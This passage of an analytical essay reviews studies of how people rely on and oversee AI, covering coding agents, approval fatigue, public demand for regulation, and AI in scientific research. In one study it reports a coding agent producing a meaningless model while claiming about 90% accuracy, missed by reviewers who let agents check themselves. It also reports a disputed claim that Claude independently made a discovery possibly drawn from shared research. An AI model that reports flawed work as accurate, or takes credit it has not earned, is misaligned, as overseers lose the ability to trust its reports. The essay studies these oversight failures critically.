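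This is the best evidence among these studies that people who believe a system is accurate rely on it more. But Biswas and colleagues gave participants only two options, so they could not both use the AI's output and check it, which is what most of the Milan students wanted to do. Biswas and colleagues also did not assign participants' beliefs at random, so something else, such as a wish to finish quickly, could have affected both their estimates and their choices.

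### Justified and excessive reliance

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. More trust in the system might have prevented the disaster. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute those accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the missiles on their automated settings, so less trust in the automation might have prevented them.

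A reviewer's reliance on a system is justified when, given what she knows about the system, acting on its output without a further check is the best use of her time. It is excessive when a check would have been worth the time, which is the comparison behind the insurer's break-even point. A single missed error doesn't show whether the reliance was justified or excessive. If a check would find only one trivial mistake in ten thousand cases, a reviewer is right to skip it, even though she will occasionally let such a mistake through.

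Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found a case in which following an AI's recommendations more often was associated with better results. In a field experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendation without reasons, and some used what the researchers call "narrative AI", which gives written reasons for its recommendation.

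Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it.

Companies often add explanations so that reviewers can spot bad advice. In the study by Lane and colleagues, written explanations made people follow the AI more, and their decisions were no better than those of people who saw only the recommendation. Evaluators responded to how persuasive an explanation was and how consistent it was across the judging criteria, but an explanation for a wrong recommendation can also be persuasive and consistent. The study also found some evidence that the explanations led people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential, where a human second opinion ought to help.

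Chiatti and colleagues found a similar pattern among the students in Milan. Students who could inspect and edit a diagram of the AI's interpretation of a video were more willing to delegate, but their trust matched their choices no more closely than other students' did. The groups were small, so this finding is tentative.

How often people agree with an AI can't show whether they are overseeing it well. Suppose an AI recommends accepting or rejecting each of 100 ideas and is right on 80. An evaluator working alone would be right on 65, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The table compares four ways she could work.

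| How she works | AI errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Agreement with the AI | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 13 | 28 | 59% | 65 |
| Always follows it | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80 |
| Overrules it 11 times, with good judgement | 8 | 3 | 89% | 85 |
| Overrules it 11 times, at random | About 2 | About 9 | 89% | About 73 |

If we counted only the errors she corrected, ignoring the AI would look best, even though it produces the worst decisions. The last two rows would look identical if we counted only agreement. Lane and colleagues' result is what we would expect if evaluators moved some way from the first row towards the second. They could have done better still by overruling the AI selectively, but they would need to know when it is wrong.

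Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. People have better reason to trust the accurate system, but they are also less ready for its rare mistakes.

### Shortcuts with AI agents

An AI agent can produce hundreds of lines of code in the time a person takes to read twenty, so checking its work takes far more effort than checking one recommendation. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company try to check an agent's work. Each had 30 minutes to use a coding agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm.

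The task was easy to get wrong because the data did not record who had left, so the agent had to make up a substitute. If it labeled everyone who attended few meetings as having left, and then used the number of meetings to predict who left, its predictions would look almost perfect but be useless to the firm. In the researchers' own trials, an agent that received only the written brief made this kind of mistake and reported accuracy of about 90% or more.

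Fifteen of the professionals got as far as a working model, and 11 of those models had the flaw. None of the 11 people noticed it. They and their colleagues had taken several shortcuts:

- Nine of the 20 pasted the whole brief into the agent instead of exploring the data or breaking the problem into parts.
- Nine reviewed only the surface of what came back.
- Some got the agent to check itself. A designer asked it whether the prototype met all the requirements, and a software engineer had agents criticise each other's work. Both handed in everything the brief asked for, and neither discovered that the model was meaningless.
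- One experienced data scientist gave the work to three further agents and ran out of time before he could review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said.

Trust does not explain these shortcuts well. People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI more with such work tended to be more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but the researchers did not rate their work as clearly better or worse. The designer who trusted AI least still let the agent do the work because she didn't know how to do it herself. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to," she said. She kept reading the output but admitted that she couldn't pick out the problems, so being more sceptical would not have helped her find the flaw.

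The four participants who questioned the agent's work critically were all experts in data analysis. But three of the eight experts left so much to the agent that they could explain nothing about the model they had produced.

Before the task, Ma and colleagues also asked participants to rate, on a five-level scale, how involved they stay when they work with AI. The researchers later rated each session on the same scale. Seven of the 12 novices rated themselves higher than the researchers did, and none rated themselves lower. Participants were describing their usual work, so an unfamiliar task may account for part of the gap. The gap is still a reason to be careful with surveys like Lee and colleagues', because the people least able to check may overstate how much they check.

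In a second exercise, participants reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI. More than half caught most of the mistakes visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with the underlying numbers. For example, all 20 participants missed that the analysis discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the actual figure was -0.005, which is practically zero. They had no agent to rely on in this exercise, so there is little reason to expect that staff would find such errors if a manager banned AI.

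Twenty people at one company, with half an hour each, are too few to show how common these habits are, but other developers have similar ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct once it had passed automated tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the mistake.

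Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue". Many agents ask for permission before they act, and a user who has approved dozens of harmless requests stops reading them. She may do this even if she thinks the agent is mediocre, because she is tired and each request looks like the last. A warning that AI makes mistakes would not restore her attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend changing the work instead, for example by rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and making the agent stop at a few points where a human decision matters.

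## What surveys and message experiments show about public demand for oversight

Most adults can vote for politicians who promise to require human review of AI agents' code. If stories about AI make the public want less oversight, legislators have less reason to require it. In experiments, frightening messages about AI mostly increased demand for government action, and an optimistic message about jobs slightly reduced it. Nobody has shown that a single message has a lasting effect.

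### Warnings of extinction and worry about present harms

Critics of warnings about superintelligence say these warnings distract people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

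The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about AI's present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

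Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
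|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's ability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

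The p-values account for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Six of the seven changes in the ratings are increases, whereas the ratings should have fallen if the headlines distracted people. The exception, a 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the third. The third experiment's result is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The headlines may therefore distract people slightly, but probably not enough to change many people's priorities.

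In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. The experiments measured how much individuals worry, not how parliaments, newspapers and charitable foundations divide their limited time and money.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction theory but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

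Events in 2023, when warnings of extinction became front-page news, don't settle the question either. The US executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later focused mostly on extreme dangers. We can't tell what either government would have done without those warnings.

Worrying about AI is also different from wanting oversight of it. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about petitions and support for AI governance, but their article reports results only for perceived capability, likelihood and impact.

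### Hopeful and gloomy politicians

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured demand for government action directly. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some people read a statement by a fictional politician who said that automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs. Others read that these technologies would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. The rest read either a balanced statement or nothing.

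Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. An optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and a balanced one that gave both sides raised it by 4.

In the statements, the optimist also promised to promote AI, and the pessimist promised to protect workers from it. Some people may have agreed with the proposed policy without changing their minds about the technology.

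The results for particular policies are harder to interpret. All three statements, including the optimistic one, seem to have slightly increased support for regulating technology companies or breaking them up, though the evidence was borderline. People can apparently say that politicians should leave AI alone and then choose stronger regulation from a list, so a small shift in answers to the general question doesn't reliably show which laws they would accept.

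Survey answers are also a poor guide to what people would do. The pessimistic statement didn't make people more willing to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements made them about 3 points less willing. Around 43% of all participants said they would sign one of the petitions on offer, but only about 3% did.

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups. That sample was probably large enough to detect the original differences if they had lasted. But people hear stories about AI repeatedly over years, and an experiment that uses one short statement can't show the effect of that repetition.

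The participants read about jobs. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to testing stories of all-powerful AI. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about how powerful future AI could become.

The fearful article raised people's estimates of the danger most. All three articles increased support for regulation, but the hopeful one increased it most, partly because it made people think regulation could work. This fits Witte's theory that frightened people take protective action only if they believe it will be effective. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, perhaps because a pause doesn't require much faith in regulators.

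The hopeful article described a danger that people could deal with. The hope in Altman's genie comes instead from the machine's own capability. That kind of hope might well reduce demand for regulation, as the optimistic politician did.

Support for regulation may also have little influence on legislators if voters care more about other things. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that people broadly favour strong AI rules but rank the issue low against others. The Centre for Future Generations and its partners, who published the paper, tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. These organisations want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work, but they did not test which fears are justified.

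### Before and after ChatGPT

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked the Swiss public directly about human control. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and 1,488 in July and August 2023.

Both surveys asked about the same seven decisions:

- identifying fake news on a social network
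- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing job applicants to interview
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30% on average across these decisions. Acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven decisions according to one part of the paper, and for five according to another. People also wanted more human control over five of the seven. The table shows how people thought these decisions should be made.

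| Preferred arrangement | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a person always checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Support fell for having a person check an AI's decisions and rose only for excluding AI altogether, though Baumann and colleagues describe this as increased demand for human oversight. If the insurer described earlier hired more reviewers, it would satisfy the people in the second row but not those in the fourth.

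Both the stories people heard after ChatGPT appeared and their own experience with it could explain the change. News coverage of AI in Switzerland grew enormously, and some of it was about superintelligence. But by summer 2023, about 45% of respondents had also tried ChatGPT. Someone who has seen it invent a court case has good reason to want a person to decide on her loan, whatever she has read about the future. Baumann and colleagues suggest that reports of AI's weaknesses, such as bias and invented facts, contributed too.

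A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, because everyone in Switzerland lived through the same 17 months, and no similar group got only the chatbot or only the stories. Unrelated events could also have mattered. For example, the rescue of Credit Suisse, one of the country's two largest banks, in March 2023 may have changed how people felt about the way banks make decisions. Baumann and colleagues say that their study doesn't identify the causes.

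The survey's instructions make it harder to attribute the responses to stories about all-powerful AI. Respondents read that "artificial intelligence" meant systems in use today and their obvious further developments, not "unrealistic" ones like Skynet or HAL 9000, the murderous computers in *Terminator* and *2001*. If they followed this instruction, they were judging ordinary software. But Baumann and colleagues can't be sure they did, and a frightening film may influence even people who are trying to ignore it.

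Acceptance fell among people with less education but stayed fairly stable among university graduates. It fell among women in five of the seven cases, but among men only for loans. Any explanation based on national news coverage has to account for these differences.

### When AI does the government's work

An experiment can isolate the effect of a description, though only an imaginary one. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK who read about three public services: processing tax returns, approving welfare benefits and assessing prisoners for bail. For each service, people read one of five descriptions, chosen at random. In one, human officials did the work, slowly and with occasional mistakes. In another, AI did it faster and more cheaply. The other three praised the AI in the same way and then added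 a problem. In the tax version, these problems were as follows:

- The tax office had laid off so many auditors that it could no longer find or correct the AI's errors (dependency).
- The remaining officials approved the AI's decisions without reading them, and the AI also handled first appeals (contestability).
- The manufacturer would not reveal how the AI made its decisions (assessability).

The purely favourable description raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, as the researchers had predicted. But it also raised people's sense that they were losing control, from 4.14 to 4.50. People can therefore believe that AI makes the state work better and still feel that they have less say in it.

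The descriptions that included problems had much larger effects. The sense of lost control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, and people trusted the government less than when humans did the work. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

The favourable description also reduced the share of people who wanted more AI, from 45.4% to 23%. The state it described already used AI, so people who had wanted the state to modernise may have been satisfied rather than put off.

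The researchers conclude that awareness of the risks of delegation turns people against AI. But the descriptions participants read were rather loaded. In one, the tax authority is "at the mercy of the AI system", and in another, the result is a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Nobody read about human officials who were just as secretive or who ignored appeals, so we can't tell how much of the reaction was to AI and how much to bad government.

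The experiment also asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI or the same amount. It didn't offer the option of keeping the AI and hiring enough auditors to check it. Anyone who preferred that had to choose "less AI" or "the same amount".

### Who wants strict rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI.

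The researchers then showed people pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preferences for government control over company control and for international rules over national ones were each about a quarter as large.

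People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. Left- or right-wing views made no difference. If stories of powerful machines make AI seem riskier and more unpredictable, we would expect those stories to increase demand for strict rules. But Lundgren and Tallberg didn't assign these perceptions at random. Some people may distrust new technology in general, and so both see AI as risky and want it regulated.

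Respondents with high incomes, a lot of education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. They also more strongly preferred government control to company control. People like them decide how much checking an organisation does, and a poll of the general public may overstate how much the typical manager cares about safety.

Whether people view AI favourably seems to depend partly on their attitude to science as a whole. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries or territories. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of thinking that AI is good for humanity. Across eleven groups of respondents sorted by their other values and social position, the share with a favourable view ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2%.

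The survey question about AI didn't cover oversight, so it can't show whether optimists want less oversight. The West Point cadets were enthusiastic about AI but followed its wrong advice less often than the public did.

### Inevitable machines and obsolete people

There seems to be no published experiment that tests whether telling people that AI development is inevitable, or that human judgement is obsolete, changes their support for regulation. This is a large gap, because the inevitability claim bears most directly on regulation.

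Several studies come close to testing how these stories affect support for oversight. In an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), which Battiston and colleagues describe, workers watched a video of a language model doing the task they did most often in their own jobs. This affected their support for restrictive policies such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The video showed people that a machine could do part of their work, but it did not tell them that nobody needs their judgement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave some AI experts an extract from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Despite the title, the researchers chose it as a warning that focuses on technologies other than AI, to compare experts' reactions to arguments for AI safety.

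Wuttke and colleagues' dependency description is closer to the irrelevance story, since the tax office decides it can do without most of its auditors. But the description then presents this decision as a mistake, because nobody is left who can find the AI's errors. A proper test of the irrelevance story would also need a version in which the auditors are gone and their absence causes no problems.

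Fear of losing jobs to AI is common. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, 66% of the people who read no statement expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 24% expected it to increase them. None of the political statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. People seem to have worried more about society than about themselves, and about employment rather than whether human judgement is still worth having. People who expect AI to take their jobs may still think they do the work better than AI does.

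An experiment on how the belief that AI is inevitable affects support for oversight would have to ask separately about rules on developing AI and rules on using it. Someone who has given up on rules for development might want rules for use even more, because she expects to deal with automated decisions for the rest of her life. A single question about whether AI "needs regulation" would not distinguish between the two.

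## How belief in AI affects scientific research and its checking

Scientists have more papers to read than they can manage, and their careers depend on publishing, so the prospect of a machine that helps with both is very attractive to them. This may weaken their resistance to stories about AI, even though they check claims as part of their job and we might expect them to resist such stories better than voters or insurance reviewers do.

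Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that this attraction could lead scientists to produce more and understand less. In recent publications on how AI might improve research, they found that scientists imagined it in four roles.

| Role | Stage of research | Problem | What scientists imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Planning a study | There is too much literature, of uneven quality | AI reads and summarises it, then suggests hypotheses |
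| Surrogate | Collecting data | Data are slow or expensive to collect | AI generates data, for example by answering surveys in place of people |
| Quant | Analysing data | Datasets are too large or complex for people | AI finds patterns, including some that human minds can't grasp |
| Arbiter | Peer review | There are too many papers, and reviewers are biased | AI judges papers and predicts which findings other teams could reproduce |

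Each role promises to overcome a human limit, so these are smaller versions of the stories that company heads tell about AI in general. One computer scientist even imagined a "tireless" Oracle in a future where machines do most of the reading of research. Messeri and Crockett's argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists have limited time and attention, and they have biases.
2. They hear that AI has none of these weaknesses.
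3. They therefore trust it as they would trust an expert colleague.
4. They mistake what the AI can do for something they understand themselves.
5. Research that uses AI is cheaper and faster, so it multiplies, and questions that don't suit AI get less attention.
6. Scientists don't notice this narrowing, because they think they understand more than ever.

The third step is an inference from experiments on people in general, who trust AI more when a task seems objective, requires deliberation, or comes with a heavy workload. Scientific research has all these features. Claims that AI finds patterns too deep for human minds may add to that trust, much as the idea of enchanted determinism would predict.

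The evidence for the fourth step is more direct. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, though they had no basis for saying so. In another, students overestimated their own knowledge after answering test questions with help from AI.

### Three illusions

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that we understand something more deeply than we do. Suppose a medical researcher trains a program that predicts with 97% accuracy which pneumonia patients will die, and concludes that she knows what kills them. The program may have relied on which patients were in intensive care. Being there predicts death well because doctors send the sickest patients there, but moving them out wouldn't save them.

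The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that we are considering every testable hypothesis, when we are considering only those AI can test. A psychologist who studies generosity with chatbots as Surrogates can test hundreds of ideas about what people say they would give, but not whether they give more when a collector is standing in front of them, and she may forget to consider that question. Something similar happened without AI when online studies became popular in social science, and researchers used more questionnaires and observed less behaviour.

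The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI has no point of view, or that it can represent every point of view. For example, a research funder might train an Arbiter on its past decisions. If the funder's panels had undervalued proposals from small universities, the Arbiter would learn to do the same. An applicant would then find it harder to complain of bias because no person had scored the proposal.

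Messeri and Crockett based this argument on a reading of the literature. They didn't measure how many scientists have these illusions, or whether scientists who trust AI check their results less. Published proposals may also overstate what scientists believe, since researchers often exaggerate a little to get funding.

Messeri and Crockett think the risks of AI in research may be low when scientists use it for routine tasks, or to write code they could have written themselves. But they say that better AI won't remove the illusions and may make them worse. That is convincing for the illusion of explanatory depth, because someone who gets a correct answer from a perfect Oracle may still not know why it is correct. It is less convincing for the illusion of exploratory breadth, since a more capable AI might be able to test more kinds of hypothesis.

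### Bigger careers and narrower topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether AI narrows research. *Nature* has accepted a revised version. The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where people develop AI methods instead of just using them.

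Researchers trained a language model to identify, from a paper's title and abstract, whether the research had used AI. Checked against experts' labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of flagged papers that had used AI with the share of AI papers that it flagged. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it could expect to lead their first project after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for the others.

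To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how widely batches of papers were spread. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. They clustered on topics with plentiful data, and a topic's popularity and funding explained almost none of the clustering.

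The 4.63% is a difference between two kinds of paper, not a measure of how much science as a whole has narrowed. Science narrows only if AI papers replace work on other subjects rather than add to it. Replacement is likely when a scientist has time for only one project and knows which kind gets cited.

The career advantages may partly reflect who chooses to use AI. A scientist in a rich laboratory can afford computing power and assistants, and would probably publish a lot anyway. Hao and colleagues also sorted people in their career data by whether they had published AI papers, which makes prolific scientists more likely to count as AI users. If each paper had a 2% chance of using AI, someone with 5 papers would have about a 10% chance of counting as an AI user, while someone with 50 papers would have a 64% chance. The AI users would then look far more productive even if AI had no effect.

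Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage, which they take as a sign that AI itself contributes. But they say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Two other results bear more directly on checking. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Scientists who don't know about each other's work can't notice that their results conflict. AI teams also had fewer junior members, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 on non-AI teams. Junior scientists do much of the experimental work and data analysis, so a smaller team may have fewer people who could spot a mistake in the data. Neither figure measures mistakes, though, and Hao and colleagues point out that many people working on the same topic may also replicate each other's findings more.

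These results fit Messeri and Crockett's prediction of narrower research, but they don't show that scientists had any illusion about it. A biologist may know she is neglecting a more important question but choose one with plenty of data because it will get her a job. Most of the papers also predate modern chatbots, which can help with questions that have no large dataset. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls AI's net effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous, because AI may make it easier to search close to what scientists already know and harder to search far from it.

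### Three reviewers with one AI

Journals usually ask a few other scientists to check a paper for mistakes before publishing it. Researchers have proposed that AI should screen submissions, write reviews and predict which findings will replicate. As Messeri and Crockett note, some of these proposals include warnings against fully replacing human experts at present, but the vision of AI as an "Arbiter" of research suggests a future in which those warnings will no longer be needed.

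Reviewers who rely on AI could weaken peer review even if they are right that it finds more errors than they do. Suppose a human reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a serious error and an AI has a 60% chance. Three people working independently would all miss the error 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time, so the journal would catch it about 78% of the time. If all three instead pasted the paper into the same AI and passed on its verdict, they would miss the same errors, and the journal would catch the error only 60% of the time.

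Each reviewer now catches 60% of errors instead of 40%, but the journal as a whole catches fewer than before. In this example, the irrelevance story is true of each reviewer alone, because the AI outperforms her, but false of the three together. The journal would do best to keep its three independent reviewers and add the AI as a fourth. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, the four would catch 91% of errors.

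Three matching reports from reviewers would normally reassure an editor, but if all three came from the same AI program, they give her no more evidence than one would. She therefore needs to know whether her reviewers formed their own opinions before they consulted an AI.

### The 722 manuscripts

Even good reviewers can read only a limited amount. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI sorted them into 372 families of related results. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

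International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claimed results a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. It notes that experts usually need months or years to accept results this important.

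OpenAI had translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, and said that some of the others could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had none. At an optimistic two weeks each, one specialist would need more than eight years to check them all, whereas producing them would have taken about 27 days of ChatGPT Pro time.

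OpenAI made its first corrections within a day, revising 14 manuscripts and withdrawing three others because of a sign error. The error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company said it had found the problem in an internal audit, and a representative said about half the results had been released without full verification.

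OpenAI deserves some credit for warning readers and correcting mistakes quickly in public. But it published before much of the checking was done, so it got the attention on release day while mathematicians will have to do much of the remaining work. The insurer's manager had a similar incentive when errors mostly hurt her customers. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results, which would cover part of the cost of the mathematicians' work.

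News reports disagreed on whether anyone outside OpenAI had checked the work. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed the findings. OpenAI had consulted the group about how to publish, and a hurried reader could easily mistake that for checking the proofs.

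The group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, and to avoid using them as marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave an average for computing power but withheld the prompts and the figures for individual problems.

OpenAI claimed that the proofs are correct and that a single AI agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. A mathematician can check the first claim by reading the proofs. The prompts matter for the second claim, which is the one that supports stories of all-powerful AI. Nobody can check it from the paper itself, because a correct proof could have come from one attempt or a thousand, with or without a hint from an expert. Engadget reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the single-agent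 claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

The release's spectacular claim seems to have made at least some mathematicians more careful, not less. The Association for Human Mathematics asked colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and said that the results needed particularly careful evaluation. But mathematicians have limited time, so many of the manuscripts may go unread for years.

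### What a formal proof can settle

Mathematics also provides the best case that AI can strengthen checking. OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) and said that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Formal proof reduces that dependence on experts. In Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The program rejects any invalid step, regardless of the author's confidence or reputation.

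*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, presents formal proof checking in Lean as a remedy for the unreliability of language models. Lean rejects invalid proofs, however many an AI produces. People's beliefs about AI don't affect this part of the check, since an enthusiast and a sceptic will get the same result from Lean.

OpenAI used the method more thoroughly in August 2026, when it announced solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz reported that all ten had Lean proofs with no steps left unproved. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company took responsibility for their correctness. Two months later, it chose to release far more results without waiting for all of them to be formally checked. Fewer than half of the main results had a formal proof.

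In a formal proof, Lean checks that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to check that the theorem is the intended one. For example, if someone accidentally wrote a theorem about whole numbers that are both even and odd, Lean would accept worthless proofs of almost anything about them, because no such numbers exist. Reading the theorem's statement and definitions is much quicker than checking a long proof, but it takes someone who knows the subject well.

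Lean can't check whether a result is new or important either. Similar judgements mattered when the original authors rejected two AI-written research papers. Human reviewers are therefore becoming less necessary for checking individual steps, but AI gives them many more theorems to interpret.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

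Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase from viruses that infect bacteria. It filed a report for people to review, and human scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

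The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude appeared to be the first to recognise a repeating pattern and an additional protein as parts of a larger system. The enzyme was already known, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

Even so, Amodei cited the finding to the UN Security Council on the day of the announcement. He called it preliminary but said it might be a new way to edit genes, and he predicted "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The work had not been peer reviewed. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, presented it to *Smithsonian* readers as a major advance because the AI had worked "mostly on its own".

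Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, then said that his unpublished research described essentially the same thing. In TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR*, he says his group found the enzyme in 2022. He had used Claude extensively and had shared drafts of his dissertation with it. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had also been sharing its research with Claude.

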